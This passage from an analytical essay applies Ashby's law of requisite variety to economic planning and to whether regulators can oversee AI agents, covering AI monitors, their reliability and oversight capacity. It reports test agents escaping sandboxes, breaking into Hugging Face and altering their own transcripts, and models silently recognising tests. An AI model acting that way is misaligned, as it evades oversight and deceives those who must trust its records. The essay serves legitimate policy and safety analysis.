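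Cybersyn therefore does not settle whether cybernetic management can work for an economy. It is good evidence that a poor country with one computer and some unused telex machines could cut the delay in its economic information from months to days, and that this was useful in an emergency.

### Variety at the right scale

The mechanics facing 2,000 identical breakdowns had enough variety but could not act in enough places at once. Bar-Yam (2004), in *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, pointed out that the law of requisite variety does not account for how the parts of a system must act together. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, prove a version of the law that does. It states that an effective system must have at least as much variety as the relevant part of its environment at every *scale*. Scale here means the number of parts that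 act together.

One can find the variety at each scale by dividing the system into more and more parts and adding up the bits needed to describe each part separately. Suppose there are four switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the first two always match. Describing all four together takes 3 bits. If they are split so that the matching switches are in different halves, each half takes 2 bits, for a total of 4. The total is one bit higher because it counts the bit shared by the two halves twice. The 3 bits for the whole system are its variety at scale 1, and the extra bit is its variety at scale 2.

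The proof uses the fact that splitting any part into A and B adds H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B), the mutual information between A and B. If a system matches its environment, each of its parts responds differently to every condition that requires a different response from that part, so an observer could work out the condition from the response. Two parts of the system must therefore share at least as much information as the two matching parts of the environment. For example, if two rooms always get cold together, thermostats that match them must also switch on together.

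A system's variety in bits, summed over all scales, equals the total variety of its individual parts, however they are connected. Unless an organisation adds people or gives them more choices, it can therefore gain variety at a large scale only by giving some up at a smaller one.

Suppose a region has seven clinics: a head clinic and two districts of three. Each clinic makes three yes-or-no decisions a week, so there are 21 in all. The region could organise them in three ways.

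| Who decides | Bits at scale 1 | Bits at each of scales 2 and 3 | Bits at each of scales 4 to 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each clinic, independently | 21 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| The head clinic, for everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Shared: one decision for the region, one for each district, one for each clinic | 11 | 3 | 1 | 21 |

(In the shared arrangement, the head clinic also makes the district-level decision for itself.)

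In an ordinary week, patients differ from clinic to clinic, and each of the 21 decisions may need its own answer. The head clinic can supply only 3 bits, so central control falls 18 bits short. If an infection spreads, all seven clinics may have to switch to vaccination in the same week for the effort to succeed. This requires only 1 bit, but at every scale up to 7. Independent clinics have 21 bits at scale 1 and none at larger scales. If each clinic decided whether to switch by tossing a coin, all seven would make the right choice one week in 128.

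Reorganisation has limits too. If the region needed all 21 local decisions as well as a joint one about vaccination, the clinics would have to make 28 decisions a week between them. They can make only 21 however they are organised, so they would need more capacity. Alternatively, as in Beer's model, they could usually decide alone and follow the head clinic during an epidemic, as long as somebody recognised the epidemic in time.

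The law does not require anyone to be in charge. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam stress that their mathematics describes which behaviours occur together, not what causes them. If all seven clinics read the same weekly infection count and start vaccinating when it passes 100, they act together without anyone giving orders. But they need a common signal and a common rule, and somebody usually has to arrange both.

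The system must also be divided in the right places. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of four people who can each lift 100 pounds and have to move two 200-pound couches. They are two pairs of friends, and each person can coordinate only with their own friend. Both couches move if each pair takes one, but neither moves if the friends in each pair are split between the couches. Similarly, a town can adapt its schools to local needs, but towns acting separately would struggle to regulate a company that operates in all of them.

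### Can anyone measure variety in a society?

A serious objection to all such uses of the law is that nobody has counted the disturbances that face a ministry of education or the responses available to it, so the law may seem to be only an analogy there. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam apply their ideas to the Vietnam War, the eurozone and the failure of planned economies, but acknowledge that they have not precisely calculated the variety at each scale in any of their examples. They use rough proxies and argue that more precision is unnecessary when even an approximate comparison reveals a large mismatch.

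This defence works when there are at least rough numbers for both sides. In the crash of May 2010, the traders who usually steadied the market never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, while one seller wanted to sell 75,000. Rough figures are enough to show a mismatch that large. But these figures exist because the exchange recorded every trade, and they measure the size of the response, not its variety.

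Without measurements of variety, the law of requisite variety can explain too much. One can say that a centralised government failed because it lacked local variety, or that a decentralised one failed because it lacked variety at a large scale. When the failure is the only evidence that variety was lacking, the law adds nothing to the observation that the government failed.

A testable version of the claim would need several measurements. Suppose a country has 100 towns, and a ministry chooses one of four school timetables for all of them each year. Somebody must first define the set of acceptable outcomes, for example attendance above 90%. Researchers must then find out which timetables meet that standard in which towns. Attendance records show only how well the chosen timetable worked, so comparable towns would have to try different ones.

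The researchers also need to know how the towns' needs vary together. Suppose that in a given year exactly one of the four timetables works in any town, and that each timetable is equally likely to work.

| How needs vary | Variety of the towns' needs | Timetables the ministry must be able to use at once |
|---|---|---|
| All towns always need the same timetable | 2 bits | 1 |
| Coastal towns share one need and inland towns share another | 4 bits | Up to 2 |
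| Every town's need is independent | 200 bits | Up to 4, chosen town by town |

A single national timetable supplies 2 bits of variety. That is enough in the first case but far too little in the third, where it would fail in about 75 towns a year. The numbers of towns and timetables are the same in every case, so counting them would not show whether the ministry had enough variety.

Finally, researchers should measure the ministry's capacity separately from its results. They could count how many different timetables it can administer, measure how long it takes to change one, and then predict, before the school year starts, how many towns will miss the standard. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's theorem suits this test because researchers can use it to detect a mismatch from separate data on the system and its environment, if they know which part of the system deals with which part of the environment.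 They cannot use it to show that the two match, since a ministry with plenty of timetables may still choose the wrong ones.

People can also change the table while researchers are measuring it because, unlike water being heated, they can object to what a regulator does. Medina describes how Chilean workers, whom the factory models treated as an input to production, could criticise and resist the state's actions. If parents respond to a new timetable by moving their children to another town's schools, the needs of both towns change. A measurement made before a rule takes effect may be out of date soon afterwards, and the researchers would have to repeat it.

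## Do human institutions have enough variety to regulate AI agents?

Ashby's law seems to support the forecast that human institutions will be unable to regulate AI agents. Officials can read, decide and act only so fast, while agents are numerous, work day and night and affect one another in ways nobody can list. If the institutions' shortfall in variety is large enough, reforming office procedure will not close it, just as better maps would not have helped Ashby's general, who would have needed to dictate for 333 hours a day.

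Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Harmful disturbances from agent ecosystems need different responses.
2. They arrive in greater variety, and faster, than institutions can sense, decide and act.
3. Institutions cannot add enough capacity to catch up.
4. The disturbances have no regularity that a regulator could exploit.

If all four are true, some essential variables will leave their acceptable ranges.

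That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because every institution lets some disturbances through. Police forces do not prevent every burglary, yet few people infer that burglary is out of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly argues that people and organisations lose some control all the time, and that what matters is whether they can recover. The conclusion would be alarming if the premises were shown to hold for a specific variable that must not leave its range even once, such as the solvency of a payment system.

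### Who makes the argument, and how formally

Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, applies the law to superintelligent AI, which he expects could work hundreds of times faster than people. He takes the law to mean that a controller needs as many "knobs and dials" as the system has degrees of freedom, and compares humanity's position to that of a fern trying to control General Motors. The analogy relies on the popular version of the law, which counts everything a system can do. A safety inspector has far fewer degrees of freedom than a car company but can still keep cars with bad brakes off the road. The fern can't control the company because it can't perceive or act on anything the company does.

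Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, come closer to a proof. They argue that unaided human oversight of a company's agents "fails mathematically, not managerially", because the variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially while a person's variety is fixed. Their first formula states that oversight must satisfy

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the entropy of the overseer's responses, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the agents that remains once the responses are known. But this is true of any two variables, so no overseer could ever fail the test. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the agents and the overseer, which never exceeds H(O). An overseer who slept all day would pass, with zero on both sides.

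Their second formula is a genuine condition:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents).

G is the gain from tools such as automatic triage and summaries. The condition must hold at the busiest moment, not just on average, and Telukunta and colleagues want companies to block any deployment that fails to meet it. Their three empirical studies classify past failures, software tools and deployments, but do not measure the quantities in the formula.

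Combinatorial growth is also less of a problem than it sounds, because supervisors' joint responses multiply in the same way as agents' joint actions. A hundred agents with ten possible actions each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint actions, or about 332 bits of variety, which is a hundred times the 3.32 bits of one agent. Interactions between the agents can produce surprising combinations, but they can't raise the total above 332 bits. A hundred supervisors with ten possible responses each would also have 332 bits. Oversight falls behind when the number of agents per supervisor rises, which is likely if a company can deploy a new agent in minutes but needs months to hire a person.

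*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* applies the law of requisite variety to audits. It argues that a one-time audit is "in the wrong class" as the only form of oversight for a fleet of agents, because the agents keep generating new behaviour after the auditor has left. A thermostat that read the temperature once a year would fail for the same reason. The paper describes its argument as a qualitative application of the law, not an information-theoretic proof.

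Real measurement is possible in the much narrower case of AI judges, models that score other models' work. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* notes that a score from 1 to 5 can carry at most 2.32 bits, and the scores in one of its experiments carried only 1.56. The feedback loop scored −0.120 when the judge saw none of the constraints in the original instruction, +0.042 when it saw 63% of them, and +0.048 when it saw them all. Reports also worked better when they were more accurate, which was not the same as containing more bits.

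| Source | Who or what does the regulating | How formal the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | People controlling superintelligent AI | Analogy |
| *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* | A periodic audit of a fleet of agents | Qualitative application of the law |
| *Reframing AI Loss of Control* | Individuals, organisations and humanity | Conceptual framework with cases |
| Telukunta and colleagues | People supervising a company's agents | Two inequalities, one of them always true |
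| *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* | AI models judging other models' work | Measured channel and experiments |

More ambitious claims have fewer measurements to support them. The pessimists may still be right, but their case depends on its premises, not on the authority of a theorem.

### One response can cover many disturbances

Cyberattacks in autumn 2026 offer some evidence against the claim that harmful disturbances need different responses. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. The number of attacks therefore rose much more than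 the number of different defences needed.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a similar flood in science, where AI lets people mass-produce poor papers. A large online archive responded by accepting computer-science surveys and position papers only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. This rule dealt with thousands of submissions without anyone having to read them. It also kept out good papers that had not yet been reviewed, which the archive evidently judged acceptable.

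Incident counts can also overstate variety. In a hypothetical case from Telukunta and colleagues, one agent mistakes a harmless login for a stolen password and records this in a shared memory. Other agents read the record and start locking accounts and isolating devices. The human team receives thousands of plausible tickets, all caused by one false entry. Answering each ticket would overwhelm the team, but it would need only two kinds of response to correct the entry and reverse the lockouts.

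A blunt response such as shutting down every agent would stop almost any harm that agents do, but it is a good response only while people can manage without them. Once a hospital relies on agents to order its drugs, an acceptable outcome has to include a steady supply of drugs, and a shutdown itself becomes a disturbance. An institution may therefore need a wider range of responses as society comes to depend on agents, even if the agents don't change.

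Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that an automatic emergency stop needs a trigger that someone has specified in advance, which is hard to do when agents face new situations. They add that rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an agent has sent money or published a secret.

Some harms also can't be seen in any single action. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* describes a hypothetical bank where agent A is allowed to read confidential papers about a merger and agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The harm occurs only if something A read reaches the desk through B. Stopping all of B's messages would prevent the harm but also stop the bank's ordinary business, so a supervisor who wants to avoid both has to know which messages derive from the papers.

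The number of responses needed depends on the variable being regulated. A few standard precautions may hold down the number of break-ins, but keeping a secret inside a busy organisation takes much finer control.

### An estimate of capacity

Even if an AI system were perfectly honest and referred every doubtful decision to a human, people could answer only a limited number each day. Whether they could keep up would depend on how fast the number of important decisions grew.

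The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. Ashby's general, at 500 bits a minute, dictated at about 8. A regulator with 1,000 officials working eight-hour days could then process

1,000 × 28,800 seconds × 10 bits = 288 million bits a day.

Suppose that one million agents each make 100 consequential choices a day, each among about 1,000 options, or 10 bits. Their choices total a billion bits a day, of which the officials could match 29%. Other assumptions give very different answers.

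| Number of agents | Share of choices that need their own response | Bits a day to match | Officials' capacity compared with the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | All | 1 billion | 29% |
| 100 million | All | 100 billion | 0.29% |
| 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | 288% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 28,800% |

Whether officials have enough variety to regulate AI agents depends on the share of the agents' choices that need their own official response. Nobody has measured this share, which could be one in ten or one in a million. With 100 million agents, officials would have just enough responses if about one choice in 350 needed its own.

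The surplus in the third row doesn't count the work of finding the choices that matter. If the officials had to read all 10 billion choices to pick out 10 million, they would again have to process 100 billion bits. They have spare capacity only if someone or something else sorts the choices well.

The figure of 10 bits a second is also generous. An official would settle a 10-bit choice in one second at that speed, but deciding whether an agent has broken a rule usually means reading a file. If each case takes ten minutes, an official can settle 48 a day and the whole office 48,000, which is 600 times fewer than the bit rate allows. The 10 million cases in the third row would then need about 208,000 officials. An estimate in bits can show that a task is impossible but not that it is feasible, because it gives only an upper limit on capacity.

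Developers on GitHub merge 3.6 million pull requests each day. If agents drafted 40% of them, checking those at ten minutes each would occupy 30,000 people. No public regulator has to do this, since each project's owners can check their own changes, and a mistake in most of them would harm nobody else. A regulator needs to deal only with the few changes that could, for example, disable a power grid, but it has to identify them before they cause harm.

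### How quickly institutions respond

The European Union's AI Act gives some idea of official response times. Article 73 covers serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those used in courts or schools. The company that provides the system must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died, or 2 if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The national authority then has seven days to act. The longest legal delay is therefore 22 days in an ordinary case and 9 for critical infrastructure. By the limit for simple feedback, a regulator with a nine-day delay can control only harms that take more than about six days to double.

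These are maximum times, and a worried company might contact the authority within an hour. But the duty to report depends on a causal link between the system and the incident, and Gardhouse and colleagues explain why this can be hard to establish for agents. The model, tools, instructions and setting may come from different firms, each with part of the evidence.

In June 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, so the August 2026 deadline that Telukunta and colleagues give for human oversight is out of date. Many agents will not count as high-risk even then.

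The rules for companies that provide general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and 24 providers have signed a code of practice on how to comply. The code's deadlines are better suited to submitting documents than to responding to emergencies. A provider has five business days after confirming its safety framework to hand it over, and may submit its report on a new model up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith.

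For anything faster, the law relies on people inside the companies that use the agents. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that "human in the loop" can mean many things, each with its own delay and workload. A person who approves only an agent's plan can't catch a wrong figure in a command the agent issues later, and checking every command takes much more reading. If the agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, the person can't prevent it.

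Asking a person for approval also doesn't guarantee that they think about the request. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), supervisors of an agent have to keep track of a large and mixed stream of information, and when approvals become routine, people make them quickly and without reflection. Early evidence suggests that people mostly deal with coding agents this way. A supervisor who can only say yes or no contributes at most one bit per decision, and none if the answer is always yes.

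*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore treats real-time intervention as necessary for irreversible actions, alongside continuous monitoring and later review. It also cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

It may be hard to prove afterwards that a human overseer could not have intervened. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* explains that an investigator must know who had the authority to stop the agent at that moment and how much time they had. An ordinary log of actions and times contains neither fact, even if the company carefully protects it from tampering. The paper proposes an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer such questions from different kinds of record, but it gives no results.

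A regulator's workload can rise suddenly. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though the reports alone cannot establish how many.

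A regulator that hears of a breach days later can't undo it, but may still be able to limit the number of breaches. An eightfold rise is three doublings. If the rise was spread evenly from the end of May to early October, the doubling time was about six weeks, long enough for an authority with a three-week delay. If nearly all of it happened after the start of September, the doubling time was less than two weeks, too short for the same authority. Even if the speed premise is true of single intrusions, it may be false of the trend, and the available figures are not enough to tell.

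### Staff and money

AI regulators have small staffs. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, spread across six units, including one for robotics and one for "AI for Societal Good". The 1,000 officials in the estimate above are eight times the AI Office's staff. Germany's draft law provided for 100 people in its national body. METR, a private organisation, employs 30 people just to evaluate AI models, mainly for the risks of autonomous action.

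Pay is one reason. The table gives annual base salaries for technical roles, as Gardhouse and colleagues compiled them.

| Employer | Salary range for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, and over $724,000 for some roles |

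European Commission hiring rules and pressure to balance nationalities slow recruitment further. The AI Office also had no clear plan for getting the computing power it needs to test advanced models, while the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

The EU could afford to hire many more specialists if its members wanted to. Paying 1,000 of them at the top of METR's range would cost $340 million a year. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice asked for only 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. The evidence suggests that governments have chosen not to add much capacity so far and recruit slowly when they try. Agents can spread faster than this. Their share of new pull requests on GitHub more than doubled in six months.

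In the second row of the estimate, the officials could match only 0.29% of what they faced. Matching all of it would take about 350,000 people, so hiring more staff would not be enough. At that scale, an institution would have to use amplification, as the mechanics with 2,000 air conditioners did.

AI is an obvious way to amplify a regulator's capacity, but it can also reduce it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how the payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna cut back on hiring, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company began recruiting people again. It had become faster on average but had a smaller range of good responses. A regulator could make the same mistake if it judged an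 AI system by the number of cases it closed, and the regulator's unusual cases might be the dangerous ones.

### Powers that nobody uses

Counting an institution's legal powers can greatly overstate its capacity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes between *intrinsic variety*, which is what a system can do, and *effective variety*, which is what it will do. Only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law, so a fire brigade that may send out only one of its twenty engines gets no benefit from the other nineteen.

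Switzerland had capable fighter aircraft in 2014, but its air force operated only during business hours. When an incident occurred outside those hours, the country had to call on France and Italy. Its own aircraft were there all night but did not increase the number of responses available.

In a more recent example, Starbucks in South Korea advertised a tumbler called a "tank" in May 2026, on the anniversary of a massacre of pro-democracy protesters. An AI tool had allegedly supplied the slogan. The approval process reportedly had four stages and seven people. Some signed without opening the attachments, nobody mentioned the date's significance, and staff added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. Although any of the seven could have objected, the process supplied no effective variety.

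European authorities have strong legal powers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Act and older product-safety law let them demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without warning, obtain source code under certain conditions, impose fines and order a product off the market. They can also ask other companies to cut off the online connections through which customers use an AI system. But using any of these powers takes staff and time. If an inspection occupied five people for two weeks, an office of 125 could carry out at most 650 a year, even if its staff did nothing else.

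The rules on human oversight have a similar gap. Providers of high-risk systems must build in oversight measures or specify them for the companies that use the systems. Those companies must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks arise, but Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as placing no clear duty on them to put the provider's measures into practice. A provider could therefore design excellent oversight measures that its customers do not use.

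Unused powers can still be useful. International rules for the largest banks sort them into categories by how much damage their failure would do, and banks in higher categories must hold more capital. Regulators keep the top category empty to deter banks from growing into it. This works as long as banks believe that regulators would impose the higher requirement. An institution's effective variety depends on what it would do if the need arose, which its past record may not show.

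This makes effective variety hard to judge from outside. If nobody has used a power in ten years, it might be deterring violations, there might have been few serious cases, or officials might be afraid to act. Drills could help tell these apart, since an authority that cannot get a harmless test system withdrawn within a week is unlikely to manage it for a profitable one whose owner objects. There is hardly any record yet to examine for high-risk AI systems.

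Anyone arguing that institutions have too little variety to regulate AI agents needs to consider how many of their legal powers they can use in time, because they might use only a few. But an institution that has the necessary powers and lacks only effective variety has an easier way to improve than one without those powers, since it could decide in advance when to act.

### When agents share a model

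Agents are predictable in some respects because many run on the same few models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three companies had 88% of the market for supplying language models to businesses in late 2025. Agents that run on the same model tend to share its blind spots. This is a constraint in Ashby's sense, so a regulator can learn about thousands of agents by studying one.

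The same similarity makes agents fail together, as with the air conditioners that shared a faulty part. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day.

| | Agents fail independently | Agents always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 10 | 10 |
| Entropy of the daily pattern | 81 bits | 0.081 bits |
| A typical day | About 10 failures | None |
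| A bad day | About 20 failures | 1,000 failures |

When the agents fail together, the pattern of failures has a thousand times less entropy than when they fail independently, and the regulator has only one problem to understand. But on one day in a hundred, the regulator needs the capacity to handle 1,000 failures at once. A team that can handle 20 a day would almost always cope with independent agents, but with identical ones it would be idle for months and then get 50 days of work at once. Low variety helps greatly if one central action, such as correcting the model, repairs every agent, but very little if somebody has to visit each customer.

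*Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives other cases where numbers alone overwhelm a system. A company that can easily answer one freedom-of-information request may miss the legal deadline if it receives 1,000 at once. An air defence that can shoot down any single missile may fail against a salvo.

Real agents fall between the two columns, because agents with the same model can have different instructions, tools and memories. They can also develop new regularities when they interact. Telukunta and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents played coordination games and developed shared conventions, as well as collective biases that no single agent had shown. A regulator could exploit such a convention, but would have to watch the group to find it, because tests on individual agents would not reveal it.

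The premise that agents' behavior has no regularities is therefore the weakest of the four. A stronger premise would be that the regularities change faster than regulators can learn them. When a supplier updates a widely used model, what a regulator has learned about thousands of agents may become outdated the same day.

### When agents respond to the regulator

In Ashby's game, the disturbance (D) moves first, and its move doesn't depend on what the regulator (R) is likely to do, just as the weather doesn't depend on a thermostat's settings. But AI agents, or the people who run them, can learn a regulator's rules and choose their actions accordingly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* leaves this case to further work.

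Suppose a regulator can handle 99 of 100 possible disturbances. If they occur at random and are equally likely, it fails 1% of the time. If an attacker knows which one it can't handle, the regulator may fail every time. An average over past disturbances is then a poor guide to future ones, because the attacker will avoid whatever the regulator has learned to stop. Similarly, the 10 million choices a day that needed their own response in the estimate may be different next month, and there may be more of them.

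Randomness can also become useful when the regulator faces an opponent who adapts. In Ashby's three-by-three game, a regulator that rolled a die let all the variety through. But suppose an inspector can visit only one of two warehouses each day, and a smuggler tries to use the other one. If the inspector alternates between them, the smuggler soon learns the pattern and after that is never caught. If the inspector tosses a coin each morning, the smuggler is caught on about half the days. Here a regulator that cannot watch everything does better by being unpredictable, although under the law for fixed disturbances this randomness would be wasteful.

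Some people study a rule in order to follow it. Most companies pay their taxes without a visit from an inspector, and most drivers slow down when they know a road has cameras. Similarly, if operators configure their agents to obey a published rule, they remove many disturbances before the regulator has to respond. Because operators act on how they expect officials to behave, officials may need to deal individually with only a small share of choices.

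A fixed list of disturbances overstates the difficulty of a regulator's task where operators comply and understates it where they look for gaps in the rules. Both can happen under one rule. For example, a limit on how fast agents may send payments might lead a thousand banks to slow their agents down and one thief to split a theft among fifty accounts. Because the banks complied, officials would have more time to look for the thief, but they would have to detect a pattern across fifty accounts that were each within the limit.

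## Giving regulators more variety, or AI agents less

If officials can't match the disturbances that AI agents cause, either the regulator needs more variety or the agents need less. AI systems could add variety by watching and correcting other AI systems while people look after the monitors, much as Ashby's twenty mechanics looked after 2,000 air conditioners. Rules about identity, permissions, communication and separation could act as what Beer called an attenuator, reducing the variety of agents' behaviour before it reaches a regulator.

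### AI systems that watch other AI systems

The Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tiers of oversight for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. AI overseers watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag anything that looks like fraud, manipulation or a danger to the whole market. A second automatic system can temporarily freeze an account or transaction while it gathers evidence. Human experts decide only the cases that are especially complex, new or important.

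The automatic tiers would have to be very selective. In the earlier estimate, 100 million agents make 10 billion consequential choices a day and 1,000 officials can settle 48,000 cases a day, so at most one choice in about 208,000 can reach a person. If the AI overseers wrongly flagged one harmless choice in a thousand, they would raise about 10 million false alarms a day. The second tier would then have to dismiss more than 99.5% of the alarms without also dismissing the real violations.

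Companies already use a simpler arrangement, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls an oversight layer. A monitor detects when an agent needs correction, and a control lets a person or a trusted program step in. The monitor is now often a language model. It commonly reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, so that the system can block an action before it does harm, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

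In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be too favourable, because OpenAI was judging its own product after the event. Even if that conclusion is correct, a monitor adds to a regulator's effective variety only while it is running, and this one was not running at the time.

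### How reliable the monitors are

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Taylor and colleagues used pre-release tests of advanced models to track the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working this way than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads only written reasoning therefore gets less information about what an agent is doing, while agents are becoming capable of doing more.

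A monitor could instead read the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one language model to put this activity into words and another to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the words have to carry information about the numbers. It does not directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, although the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model had identified a situation as a test without mentioning it in its output.

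Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. As of late 2026, a regulator can therefore use AI monitors as an extra check for failures, but not as a reason to remove other safeguards.

### Who checks the monitor?

An AI system that regulates agents can also fail, so it seems to need its own regulator, which would need another, and so on. Wang and colleagues call a regulator second-order if it acts on other regulators in response to their past performance. The chain can end with people if each level leaves much less work for the one above, as the air conditioners did for Ashby's mechanics.

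The mechanics also had an advantage that people who supervise AI monitors lack. A broken air conditioner soon makes a room hot, but a monitor that misses every violation produces the same silence as one with nothing to report. People don't have to repeat the monitor's work, but they must be able to check that:

- the monitor is running and covers every agent it should;
- it catches violations, including ones that people plant to test it;
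- its evidence comes from records that the agents cannot alter;
- an agent that it suspends really stops.

People can measure the monitor's reliability by planting violations. If they plant 300 and the monitor catches them all, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations of the same kind. But real violations may be harder to spot, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

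The evidence can also be unreliable. After the Hugging Face break-in, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Henry reports that METR found the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The alterations were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. For a payment, the receiving bank's records would be better evidence than the agent's own account.

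A developer that tests its own monitor has an interest in a good result. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, for example that monitors cover all internal uses of agents. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

Monitors may also share the faults of the agents they watch. monika_j and Hobbhahn point out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% will escape both. But if the monitors share a blind spot covering 8% of violations, at least 8% will escape both, and the second monitor will add little.

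Using a monitor from another developer may reduce this overlap, but that monitor may be less capable than the agent. Fixed rules such as spending limits may also reduce it. A spending limit will block some legitimate purchases, but if the agent cannot edit the limit, it still works when a message deceives both the agent and its AI monitor.

A slower danger is that people lose the skill to judge the monitor. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), researchers at the bank Santander, warn that a credit analyst who has not exercised judgement for years cannot meaningfully review an AI system's credit decisions. They recommend testing reviewers' competence before automation begins, then giving them regular exercises, a minimum amount of practice and periodic recertification. Half a day of practice a week would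 take a tenth of a reviewer's time. Nobody yet knows whether that would be enough, and the researchers propose measuring the quality of oversight after 6, 12 and 24 months.

Practice will not help with cases that the AI system judges better than any person can. People can then assess the system only by its results, using planted cases with known answers and independent measurements of the essential variable.

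### Identities and permissions

An *agent ID* uniquely identifies one running copy of an agent. *Identity binding* links an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible, as a number plate links a car to its owner. These measures remove disturbances that depend on one operator passing for many, though they don't prevent any particular action. Once a thief's fifty accounts are linked, for example, a single limit on each owner's total payments covers them all. Chan and colleagues cite a person who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by playing computer-generated music from many fake accounts.

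The main drawback is losing anonymity, which protects whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas. A leak could also help attackers find valuable targets. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities and reveal them only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance. An authority puts distinctive text, called a *canary*, where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that text. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when operators were not trying to hide. To trace operators who were, the researchers designed canaries that survive paraphrasing, so that removing them also makes the agent worse at its task. But a supplier can search only its own records, so the method cannot trace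 an agent that someone runs entirely on their own computer.

An ID can also carry certificates, such as one confirming that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions. But certificates can be misleading. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from one well-known company were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Untrustworthy sites may have had more reason to seek one.

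Permissions limit what an agent may do, even if it is able to do more. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe five levels of authority, ranging from a person reviewing every output to people auditing the agent only afterwards. Violations can lower an agent's level at once, but only people can raise it. Telukunta and colleagues suggest a similar system in which an agent has an allowance of poor decisions and loses autonomy as it uses this up.

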